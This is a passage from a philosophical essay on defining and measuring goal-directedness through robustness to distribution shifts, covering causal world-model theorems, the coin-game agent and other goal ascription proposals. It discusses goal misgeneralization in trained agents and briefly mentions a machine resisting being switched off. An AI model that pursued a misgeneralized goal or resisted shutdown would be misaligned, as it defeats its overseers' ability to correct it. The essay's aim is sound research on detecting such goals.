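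Richens and Everitt describe agents in a way that is close to the generalization criterion. An agent chooses actions to achieve an outcome and would act differently if it knew that their consequences had changed. A firm, for example, sets its prices to make a profit and adjusts them when supply or demand changes. They asked what an agent must know to keep its regret low across a large family of shifts.

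They proved that such an agent must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. A causal model predicts what will happen when someone changes one of those variables, whereas a list of correlations may not. For example, running sprinklers and wet lawns are correlated, but wetting the lawn with a hose does not turn on the sprinkler.

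We can illustrate the proof with an agent that wants to bet correctly on whether a lawn is wet. Suppose that turning on the sprinkler makes the lawn wet 80 per cent of the time. An experimenter announces that she will dry the lawn with probability q and otherwise turn on the sprinkler. The lawn will then be wet with probability 0.8(1 − q), so the agent should bet on "wet" until q reaches 0.375, where that probability falls to one half. An observer who doesn't know how well the sprinkler works can vary q, find where the agent changes its bet, and calculate the sprinkler's probability of wetting the lawn as 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 0.8.

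The observer can do the same with the sprinkler off. If the lawn is then wet 10 per cent of the time, the difference shows that the sprinkler affects the lawn. Richens and Everitt extended this method to every variable that affects the agent's reward, including those the agent cannot see. If the agent always acts optimally, its choices determine the whole causal model, except in finely tuned environments where some causal effects never influence the expected reward. If its regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to that regret, and weak causal links may not show up.

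The theorem requires the agent to cope with a very large family of shifts, including changes to every relevant variable and random mixtures of those changes, though the experimenter can tell it which change has occurred. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. To keep making good decisions without trying things at random, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

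Most systems we describe as having goals cope with far fewer changes than the theorem requires. A thermostat handles open windows and cold nights, but if someone connected it to an air conditioner, it would go on cooling a room that was already too cold. The theorem therefore does not show that a thermostat contains a causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less.

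They also assumed that the agent's decision does not affect its environment, which is true of bets about a lawn but not of moves in a game. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the result without this assumption.

### Why a world model is not a goal

The proof shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses one. A forum post titled *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the phrase "world model" for this reason. It compares the result to theorems that reconstruct a utility function from a person's consistent bets without showing that the person has one in mind.

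Even when an agent uses a causal model, the model does not determine what the agent uses it for. Suppose a second agent wants to lose its bets on the lawn. It bets on "dry" until q reaches 0.375 and on "wet" after that. Its bets change at the same point as the first agent's, so they reveal the same causal model, including the 80 per cent chance and the effect of the sprinkler, even though the two agents have opposite goals.

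Richens and Everitt proved more generally that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any reward that depends on the model's variables. Their method for recovering the model also takes the reward as known, so we can use it to learn what an agent with a given goal must know, but not which goal the agent has.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how policies, goals and world models are related. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal. The paper shows how to use a policy and a goal to find a world model. An observer who has only the policy needs either the goal or the world model to find the other with these methods.

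Their theorem concerns agents that receive goals as instructions. A maintenance robot, for example, might be told to repair a machine or find an engineer. To recover the world model, the observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible tasks. Suppose a jump succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the agent must make it ten times, aiming for at most r successes or for more than r. An optimal agent aims for more than r when r is 6 or less, and for at most r when r is 7 or more. From this switch, the observer can infer that the jump succeeds between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. Longer sequences of jumps give more precise estimates.

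Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have such a model. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals.

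In these experiments the goal comes from the instruction and can change with each new one, while the world model stays the same. The world model can help explain how the robot finds an engineer, but the reason it is looking for one is in the instruction. A trained agent that receives no instruction, such as the one in the coin game, would need something internal that plays the same role before we could say that it represents a goal.

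## How the verdict depends on the chosen shifts

Nobody gives the game agent an instruction, so an observer has to work out what it is pursuing from what it does in changed levels. Suppose two engineers test copies of the same agent. One moves the coin in one level out of ten, sees the agent get the coin nearly every time, and reports that it has the goal of getting the coin. The other moves the coin in every level, sees the agent miss it most of the time, and reports that it doesn't have that goal. They may agree about what the agent does in every level, so running more levels would not settle their disagreement.

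### The relativity argument

This suggests that a claim about a system's goal may be neither true nor false until someone says which changes of situation count. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The generalization criterion gives no verdict on a system until someone specifies a family of shifts.
2. Different families can give different verdicts on the same system and the same candidate goal.
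3. Nothing in the system's behaviour determines which family to use.
4. So "the system has goal G" is incomplete until someone names a family, much as "the train is moving" is incomplete until someone says relative to what.

The first premise is hard to deny, but it applies only to definitions based on what a system would do. If a goal is an inner representation, which Okasha considers the most promising account, then a cat either represents a mouse or doesn't, no matter which tests an observer chooses. Someone who takes goals to be powers might say the same. But if a power must be persistent to count as a goal, as Tugby suggests, an observer still has to choose the range of disturbances it must withstand.

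The conclusion also follows only if having a goal is the same thing as meeting the criterion. Someone who treats persistence only as evidence of a goal can accept all three premises and conclude just that different tests provide different evidence.

### A worked example

Imagine a *wall-runner*, a game agent that has run to the wall at the end of every level anyone has tried. It gets the coin in every ordinary level. In levels where someone has moved the coin, it gets the coin 25 per cent of the time, because it sometimes bumps into it on the way. (These figures are invented.)

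Let w be the proportion of moved-coin levels in the family. The average success rate for the goal "reach the coin" is then

(1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.25 = 1 − 0.75w.

If we require a score of at least 0.8, reaching the coin counts as the wall-runner's goal only if w is at most 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27. The wall-runner therefore has the goal when a quarter of the coins are moved, which gives a score of 0.81, but not when a third are moved, which gives 0.75.

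The cutoff for w depends on the pass threshold and on how often the agent gets the coin when it has been moved. If a score of 0.5 were enough, up to two thirds of the coins could be in new places. The real agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the coin in about 59 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, so with a threshold of 0.8 it would pass as long as w was below about 0.49. Shimi's generalization factor gives every environment equal weight, but whoever draws up the list of environments still sets w by deciding how many moved-coin levels to include.

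Equal weighting is also ambiguous, because it depends on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose the coin can be in any of 100 places, only one of which is beside the wall. An observer might give equal weight to "the coin is in its usual place" and "the coin is somewhere else", which makes w 0.5 and the coin's score about 0.63. Another might give equal weight to each of the 100 places, which makes w 0.99 and the score about 0.26.

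So far, the wall-runner has reached the finishing wall every time. Suppose we add mirrored levels, in which the character starts near the right-hand end and both the coin and the finishing wall are at the far left. The wall-runner still heads right and stops at the edge just behind its starting point. "Get as far right as possible" now fits its behaviour better than "reach the finishing wall".

| Ordinary levels | Moved-coin levels | Mirrored levels | Reach the coin | Reach the finishing wall | Get as far right as possible |
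|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the same agent has three goals, two goals or one, depending on the row.

The choice of family matters less if we rank the goals instead of setting a threshold. In every kind of level in the table, the agent gets as far right as possible at least as often as it reaches the finishing wall, and reaches that wall at least as often as it reaches the coin. No choice of weights can reverse this order, although the three goals would tie if the family contained only ordinary levels. So the two engineers could agree that "reach the coin" is not the best description of the agent without agreeing on w.

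When each goal fits the agent's behaviour better in some situations, the choice of situations can reverse their ranking. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied was less likely to reach the cheese when it was farther away. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such an agent takes the cheese in 90 per cent of mazes where it is near and 30 per cent of mazes where it is far, and otherwise goes to the corner. If a proportion v of the mazes have distant cheese, the agent takes the cheese at a rate of 0.9 − 0.6v, which falls below one half when v exceeds two thirds. An observer who built mostly small mazes would conclude that the agent pursued cheese, and one who built enough large ones would conclude that it pursued the corner. Both could accept that the agent usually takes the cheese when it is near, because that statement does not average over near and distant cheese.

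### The two extremes

If the family contains no real shift, every regularity in a system's behavior counts as a goal. In its training levels, the game agent always reaches the coin and the wall, passes the halfway point, and leaves the left-hand edge, so all of these would count as its goals. A rock on a hillside would have the goal of staying where it is if the tests didn't include a push.

At the other extreme, the family contains every conceivable level, including those that defeat a particular agent. Suppose an agent must pass through ten pairs of identical doors to reach the coin, and one door in each pair opens onto a pit. The pits can be arranged in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A deterministic agent with a fixed policy chooses the same doors every time until it falls, so it gets through in exactly one arrangement. If all the arrangements count equally, an agent built to collect coins succeeds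 in 1 of 1,024 levels, the same rate as an agent that picked its sequence of doors by rolling dice beforehand.

A standard based on attempts would be more lenient, because we could still predict that an agent seeking the coin would walk up to the doors. But in some conceivable levels the screen is black, the buttons do nothing, or the coin looks exactly like lava, so no agent could even try to get the coin in a way that an observer would recognize. Almost the only goals that would pass in every conceivable level are those that no system could fail to achieve, such as being somewhere in the level.

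Neither extreme distinguishes systems that have goals from systems that don't. A useful family of shifts must lie between them, but there are a great many such families.

### Goals made to fit any record

Widening the family of shifts eliminates candidate goals, but an observer can invent new ones that survive. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated a similar problem with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, say the end of this year, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so these emeralds seem to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined next year will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

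We can define goals in the same way, to fit the results we already have. Suppose an agent reached the wall in one level, fell into lava in another and stood still in a third. We define its goal as the wall in the first level, the lava in the second, the starting square in the third and the coin in every other level. The agent has a perfect record of achieving this goal. If it misses the coin in the next level, we can amend the goal again. For any record of behaviour, we can define a goal that fits it perfectly and gives whatever prediction we like about the next level.

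Goals of this kind soon become long, and Shimi's limit on complexity would exclude a list as long as the policy. But a goal with only one odd condition can be short. Goodman also argued that whether a condition looks odd depends on our vocabulary. Call an object "bleen" if it is blue and was examined before the date, or if it is green and was not examined before then. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue before the date and bleen after it, so green would seem odd to them.

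For an agent with a fixed policy, we can exclude some gerrymandered goals without testing them. One example is "reach the wall in levels played before 2030 and the coin in levels played later". If a level looks the same in 2031 as it does now, and the agent has no other way to detect the date, it will behave the same way, so an agent that now runs past the coin to the wall will not pursue this goal in 2031. This reasoning works for any condition the agent can't detect. For conditions it can detect, such as the colour of the sky, we must either test the agent or assume that the condition makes no difference.

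An observer can protect a hypothesis about a goal either by choosing a convenient family of shifts or by gerrymandering the goal's description. To keep the hypothesis that the wall-runner pursues coins, the observer could leave out most of the levels where the coin has been moved, or could include them all and reword the goal as "reach the coin if it is beside the wall, and otherwise reach the wall". Agreeing on a family of shifts therefore does little to settle the verdict unless people also agree on what may count as a goal.

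### Whether behaviour can select the family

The third premise is that we can't work out which family to use from the system's own behaviour. One could object that we should judge the system only in situations where it acts competently, since we wouldn't judge a person's goals by what she does while fainting. But whether the wall-runner acts competently in moved-coin levels depends on its goal. It does well if it is trying to reach the wall and badly if it is trying to get the coin. So we would need to know its goal before we could choose the family meant to reveal it.

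A better suggestion is to weight situations by how often the system gets itself into them. A falcon spends its time over open fields and rarely flies into tunnels, so we could ignore what it would do in a tunnel. In Shah and colleagues' shield game, the agents likewise made monsters rare by destroying them. But the experimenters chose the length of the game, which determined how much of it remained after that.

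Rare situations can also matter more than common ones. A machine might face an attempt to switch it off only once, but an observer worried that it would resist needs to include that situation among the chosen shifts.

The premise therefore seems true, but it concerns only behaviour. Something else might still select the family of shifts, such as how the system was trained or what an observer wants to predict, and several writers have proposed criteria of this kind. If one of these proposals succeeds, the conclusion that a claim about goals is incomplete would still be correct, but we could usually complete the claim in a principled way.

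### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They think a measure of goal-directedness shows only how a system relates to the framework someone uses to model it, not an underlying property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern a measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. Suppose a mouse is in a grid that contains no cheese. No move brings it closer to cheese than any other, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering at random, and the measure gives the mouse a score of 0 for pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the mouse could still have this goal, because every behaviour would score 0 there. In another example,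 a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it moves, so again every strategy works equally well.

These cases support the premise that different families give different verdicts, since the same mouse might score highly in a grid with cheese. But they don't show that the verdicts are equally good. If nothing the mouse does in a grid makes any difference, we can't use that grid to tell whether the mouse wants cheese, so we have an independent reason to leave it out. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves describe such problems as technical and easy to address.

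Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. If we separated the proteins from the rest of the cheese, we could ask which part the mouse would go for. We can always add another detail to a description of the goal and ask whether the mouse is pursuing that more detailed outcome instead.

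We could test many of these possibilities by changing the situation, such as by swapping one piece of cheese for another. But each test adds a new kind of shift to the family, and someone has to decide when to stop. The tests can therefore narrow down the goal without identifying it exactly. If the mouse ignores water and follows every kind of cheese around the maze, then under every remaining description it is after cheese or something that cheese contains.

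Rajcic and Søgaard also base an argument on how hard the calculations are. If two mice smell the same cheese and each has to guess what the other will do, the work needed to find their best strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical obstacle, but many objective facts are hard to calculate, such as the weather a month from now.

Looking inside the system may not stop the verdict from depending on the chosen shifts. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Its inner state would be the same whether or not the yellow thing was cheese, so what it is looking for depends partly on its surroundings. To find out whether it was looking for cheese or for yellow things, we would have to add something like yellow soap, and we would again be choosing a shift.

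They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that agents have no readable goals inside them, because each network only learned to separate two groups of data points and did not act in an environment.

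They recommend observing systems in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect their goals. Someone would still have to choose what to simulate. They acknowledge that people's uses of AI systems keep changing, so a simulation based on current uses might soon be out of date. They don't object to measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that the people using them state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

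### Agency relative to a frame

Related work treats dependence on the observer's choices as a normal feature of the subject. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal and argue that people can assess it only relative to a *reference frame*. A frame settles four things:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
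- how to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions
- which goals count as meaningful
- which changes in its behaviour count as adapting to circumstances

They argue that different choices on any of these points can change which systems count as agents. The control theorist Lotfi Zadeh similarly argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. For the generalization criterion, the corresponding question is which shifts a system copes with.

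The boundary of a system affects which changes count as shifts. If the system is a thermostat alone, cutting the wire to its heater changes the thermostat's circumstances, which is a shift. If the system includes the heater, the cut damages the system itself, and we would no longer be testing the same one.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem of meaningful goals with a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. We can compare a version that still responds to the weather but ignores its dial with a working thermostat whose dial is set to 20. Both keep the room at 20 degrees if we vary only the weather, but only the broken one does if we also turn the dial. The broken thermostat therefore passes a stricter test for the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees", although few people would call it the more purposeful of the two. The working thermostat does better if we reword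 the goal as "keep the room at the temperature on the dial".

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems to go further than their argument does. They show that the system doesn't determine the frame, so we have to choose one, but some choices may still be better than others. A landscape doesn't determine the scale of a map, yet a hiker has good reason to reject a map that shows a whole continent on one page. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide one. They also present their case as purely philosophical, without a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof.

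### Whether people project goals onto the world

Under the relativity argument, the result is still a fact about the system once someone has named a family of shifts. The wall-runner gets 25 per cent of moved coins whoever is watching. *Projectivism* is the more radical view that people read goals into the world, and that systems that seem to have goals may have nothing in common except the impression they make on us.

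Okasha gives three reasons to take this seriously for biological processes. First, biologists in general rarely use the term "goal-directed", although it is common in neuroscience and psychology. Second, the processes that philosophers call goal-directed have very different explanations, so learning how a tadpole becomes a frog does not help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, and scientists and philosophers may share this bias.

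The evidence of bias is a reason to distrust our first impressions, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong. People see faces in clouds, and this is no reason to doubt that other people have faces. Testing systems in changed situations can correct the bias. Someone who watches the game agent in ordinary levels will naturally think its goal is to reach the coin, and moving the coin shows that this was a mistake. If goals were only a matter of how a system strikes us, it would be hard to explain what the observer got wrong.

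Okasha finds a real pattern behind one kind of talk about goals. Evolutionary biologists often describe an animal as if it were trying to survive and reproduce. This works only if its traits serve the same end, which Okasha calls unity of purpose. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it and let the parasite complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still helps it survive, but its climbing doesn't, so a biologist who treated it as a unified agent would misunderstand it. Goals in this sense are evolutionary functions, not what the ant is tracking at the time, but the example still shows that facts about an animal can make a description in terms of goals fail.

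### The comparison with fragility

Fragility also depends on a range of conditions, yet hardly anyone doubts that some glasses are fragile. Almost anything will break if hit hard enough, and even a thin glass survives a fall onto a pillow, so calling a glass fragile describes how it responds to a certain range of treatment. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these conditions are not explicit in words like "fragile", and that philosophers disagree about whether we can identify them.

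Manley and Wasserman make this dependence explicit by proposing that an object is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of cases. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), they list context sensitivity among the things a definition of dispositions has to explain. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), Vetter discusses their example of a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force. This single weakness doesn't make the block fragile, just as an agent that touches the coin by accident in a few levels doesn't thereby have the coin as its goal.

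Vetter also shows that the result depends on what we count as a case. Suppose a plate has a 1 per cent chance of surviving any kind of drop. If we count the kinds of drop that are certain to break it, we get zero, although it breaks in 99 per cent of all drops. She recommends counting individual possible drops, each of which either breaks the plate or doesn't. For the same reason, we should score an agent by counting individual runs, not levels where it always succeeds. An agent that gets the coin in 99 per cent of its runs in every level then scores 0.99 instead of 0.

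Psychologists have found that people's judgements of dispositions follow a pattern similar to the coin score. *Context-dependence of dispositional ascriptions* proposes that people judge how strong a disposition is by adding up an object's responses across situations, weighting each response by the situation's relevance. In three experiments, people judged dispositions such as fragility and flammability to be stronger when they would show up in situations that were actual, that someone intended to bring about, or that had high stakes.

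When people sum up the glass's behaviour in one word, raising the stakes changes how much weight they give to the blows that would break it, but not which blows those are. This limits the support a projectivist might draw from these results on the grounds that the stakes are not a property of the glass. The same distinction applies to the wall-runner. Its success rates in ordinary, moved-coin and mirrored levels are facts about the agent and those levels, while w is the observer's choice and affects only the summary.

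Biologists who study robustness use such summaries openly. *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* starts from a measure by Kitano, which defines the robustness of a system as

R = ∫ ψ(p) ζ(p) dp,

where p is a disturbance, ψ(p) is its probability density and ζ(p) is how well the system performs under it. The coin score is a simple version of this with only two kinds of situation. *Control of primary metabolism by a virulence regulatory network promotes robustness*, a study of a plant pathogen, instead uses the proportion of tested disturbances under which a trait stays above a chosen threshold. The result applies only to that trait and that set of disturbances, but it allows biologists to compare different organisms facing the same set. We could likewise compare two game agents on the same levels, even if nobody could prove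 that those levels were the right ones.

The comparison with fragility also helps answer Okasha's point about different explanations. Glass, dry leaves and spider webs break for different reasons, so fragile things may not form a natural kind either. Their fragility is still not a projection, because they really do break under light stress. Systems that keep reaching an outcome by different mechanisms could likewise share a real property, even if they don't form a natural kind.

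The comparison gives less support to the claim that a system has one definite goal. Changing the range of conditions usually changes only how fragile we say a glass is, but it can change which goal we ascribe to an agent, as it did with the cheese and the corner. People rarely need to state the range for a glass because they share a rough idea of how others will handle it. They share no such idea of which levels a game agent should face, so the two engineers need to say which levels they mean before they can disagree about its goal.

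## Proposals for choosing which shifts count

The two engineers could agree on the same levels if they had a reason to prefer one family of shifts to another. Several writers have offered reasons, sometimes while trying to define agency or intelligence. A complete proposal has to specify which situations belong to the family and how much weight each one gets. The weights matter because the wall-runner's score for reaching the coin is 1 − 0.75w, where w is the proportion of levels with a moved coin.

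### Situations in which people will use the system

Someone who buys a game agent to collect coins cares about the levels it will play for them, so they might judge its goals by those levels alone. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* models a shift in a way that suits this proposal, as a change from a training distribution over levels to a *deployment distribution*, which gives the probability of each level after training. These probabilities also determine how much weight each level gets. We don't have to decide whether "the coin is somewhere else" is one possibility or ninety-nine, because we can count how often the coin turns up in each place.

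Under this proposal, the wall-runner's goals depend on its owner. If the coin is moved in 10 per cent of an owner's levels, the agent scores 0.93 for reaching the coin and passes our threshold of 0.8. If the coin is moved in 90 per cent of another owner's levels, an identical copy scores 0.33 and fails.

This is hard to accept if a goal belongs to the system, since a new owner doesn't change the program. A defender could reply that some ordinary properties depend on where a thing is used, as when a boat is seaworthy on a lake but not on the open sea. That seems a fair reply for someone deciding whether to rely on the agent. It is less helpful for predicting what the agent will do in a third set of levels, which was Shah's reason for ascribing goals.

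Frequencies also give almost no weight to rare events, so a machine that resists being switched off in one situation out of 10,000 loses only 0.0001 from its score for cooperating. An observer could give more weight to situations with higher stakes, but the weights would then depend on what the observer cares about. People also have to guess the deployment distribution before they start using a system, although the realistic simulations that *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* recommends might improve the guess.

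### Changes the system can perceive

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that a profit-maximizing firm would probably change its price if customers became more sensitive to price, but only if it knew they had. A firm that keeps its old price because it doesn't know this may still want a profit. Likewise, an agent that avoids a coin because it looks exactly like lava may still want coins.

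We could count only changes that a system can perceive and that leave its workings intact. The second condition serves the same purpose as Lewis's requirement that an object keep the relevant inner property during a test.

Moved coins appear on the screen, so the wall-runner must be tested on them. This proposal includes no weights for different kinds of change, but we could require the agent to pass in every perceptible kind. The wall-runner gets only 25 per cent of moved coins, so under that rule it does not have the goal of reaching the coin. It also fails to reach the finishing wall in mirrored levels, which rules out the goal of reaching that wall and leaves "get as far right as possible".

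It is hard to say what counts as perceiving a change. If the coin only has to appear in the picture, the wall-runner perceives it, but people often fail to notice things that reach their eyes. If the change must affect what the system does, an agent that ignores coins does not perceive them, and we would have to exclude exactly the levels that show it ignores them.

A compromise is to ask whether the agent could easily learn to respond to the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels made agents much less likely to run past it, so networks of this kind can learn to use the coin's position. But those agents were trained differently, so the result shows only that the original agent could have learned to look for the coin, not that it saw the coin and ran past.

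### Causal interventions

Kenton and colleagues define an agent more specifically, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The shifts that count are *interventions*, which deliberately change how one thing causes another.

The simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter can change p or q and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

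| Probability of going the chosen way (p) | Probability that the cheese is on the right (q) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right |

The better choice gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time in every row. A mouse that always went right would do just as well in the top and bottom rows, but it would get the cheese only 30 per cent of the time in the others.

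A mouse that adapts to both p and q might want the cheese, or it might want to be in a particular square. The experimenter can find out by cutting the causal link between the mouse's position and the cheese, so that the cheese arrives at random regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse wanted to be in that square only to get the cheese, it will stop adapting to the ice.

The experimenter can also make the mouse slide left or right at random, whatever it chooses. A mouse that was choosing its direction to get the cheese should then stop adapting its choice to where the cheese is. If it keeps adapting, it is responding to the cheese for some reason other than what the choice achieves.

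Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, a full set of such experiments identifies every decision and goal in a model. For example, agents must always choose the best policy and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. If two agents share a goal, such as a robot and the person it is helping, the method wrongly identifies them as one agent.

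Requiring a shift to be an intervention rules out few shifts. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats a shift as an intervention that turns one set of probabilities for a variable into another. It proves that, for any starting distribution and any target, some such intervention turns the first into the second. So if the coin is always beside the wall in training, an observer can choose an intervention that produces any value of w. Kenton and colleagues usefully add a comparison with a case where acting makes no difference.

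### Frozen policies and the processes that train them

A thermostat would keep cooling a cold room if someone turned its heater into a cooler, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy is frozen and would change only if it were retrained.

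The wall-runner responds to its surroundings, since it jumps over obstacles wherever they are. But if someone disconnected its jump button, it would presumably keep pressing the button at every obstacle. Its jumping therefore fails the test of whether a behavior stops once it becomes useless, and by that test the frozen wall-runner has no goal at all.

If some coins move during training, the training process adapts by producing agents that are better at getting moved coins. So if we judge the wall-runner together with its training, the combined system has the goal of reaching the coin, because that is what earned the reward.

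Neither verdict, "nothing" or "the coin", helps much with goal misgeneralization, because the engineers want to know what the agent is pursuing when it runs competently past a coin. Kenton and colleagues defend including the creation process by arguing that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. This is plausible for a thermostat but less plausible for a trained policy, because the worry is that the policy pursues something its training process did not aim at.

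A frozen policy can still adapt to a change in what its actions do if the agent has a memory. Such an agent might discover partway through a level that someone had swapped its left and right buttons, and correct for the swap without any change to its network. So the definition does not exclude all frozen policies, and Kenton and colleagues claim only that it excludes them in general.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to label certain variables as *mechanisms*, settings such as p and q that fix how other variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes to it. We can model this mouse with or without mechanism variables, but the method finds an agent only in the model that has them.

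Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. With their method, an observer no longer has to choose levels but still has to choose which variables to include in the model. If we left the cheese out of the model of the icy floor, the method would identify the mouse's position as its goal.

### All computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter included every environment that a computer program can describe. They wanted to define intelligence, which they understood as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent with policy π has universal intelligence

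Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every such environment μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's goal is always to earn reward, but each environment determines what earns it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter's formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. They based these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but choosing it would seem perverse.

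They also wanted the measure to reward sensible choices on average, even though such choices sometimes turn out badly. For example, a questioner might offer a player a series of $10 notes, handing over each one if the player says yes, while secretly planning to shoot the player for saying yes to the thirteenth. A sensible player will say yes and die, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. A game with this twist takes a longer program to describe than the same game without it, so the measure gives it less weight.

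By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it plays chess superbly but fails in nearly every other environment. A simple program that records which actions have worked well would score higher. The wall-runner would score badly for the same reason as Deep Blue.

That verdict is about the wall-runner's intelligence, not its goals. To turn the measure into a family of shifts, we could keep its weights and replace the reward with a candidate goal, such as reaching the coin. We would then average the wall-runner's success at that goal over all possible levels, giving more weight to levels with shorter descriptions.

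### Dependence on the programming language

The length of a description depends on the programming language. Suppose the coin can be in any of 100 places, one of them beside the wall. One language might give every place a number of the same length. Another might have a short command for "beside the wall", so that putting the coin anywhere else takes 7 or 10 extra bits. With b extra bits, the 99 levels where the coin has moved together have 99/2ᵇ times the weight of the ordinary level.

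| Extra bits for a moved coin | Proportion of weight on moved coins (w) | Score for reaching the coin | Goal at a threshold of 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.26 | No |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.67 | No |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.93 | Yes |

So the choice of language can decide whether the wall-runner has the goal of reaching the coin.

The choice of language can change the weights substantially, because a difference of only 10 bits in description length changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. The usual argument that the choice hardly matters is that a program written for one language will run in another if we add a translator. The shortest descriptions in two languages therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the thing described, but that number can still be large enough to affect the weights.

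Legg and Hutter accept that changing the language can change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the languages are simple, but had found no elegant way to single out one language. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, points out that the effect can be extreme. With some languages, the agent with the highest possible score takes the same action forever, because the weights heavily favor environments where any other action leads to permanently low reward.

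*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The case against Occam's razor seems stronger for goals than for intelligence. Someone who measures intelligence has a reason to credit agents that expect simple patterns, but how briefly a programmer could describe a level has no obvious bearing on whether the wall-runner wants coins. The measure is also hard to turn into a test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can approach its exact value only in the limit.

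### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy proposed a definition that uses simplicity differently. It starts from the idea that a goal-directed policy is the best one for some utility function U and some *prior* ζ, a set of initial beliefs about what the environment is like. As it stands, this idea is empty, because U could simply reward following the policy. Kosoy therefore requires the policy to be hard to match. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a U and a ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

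K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

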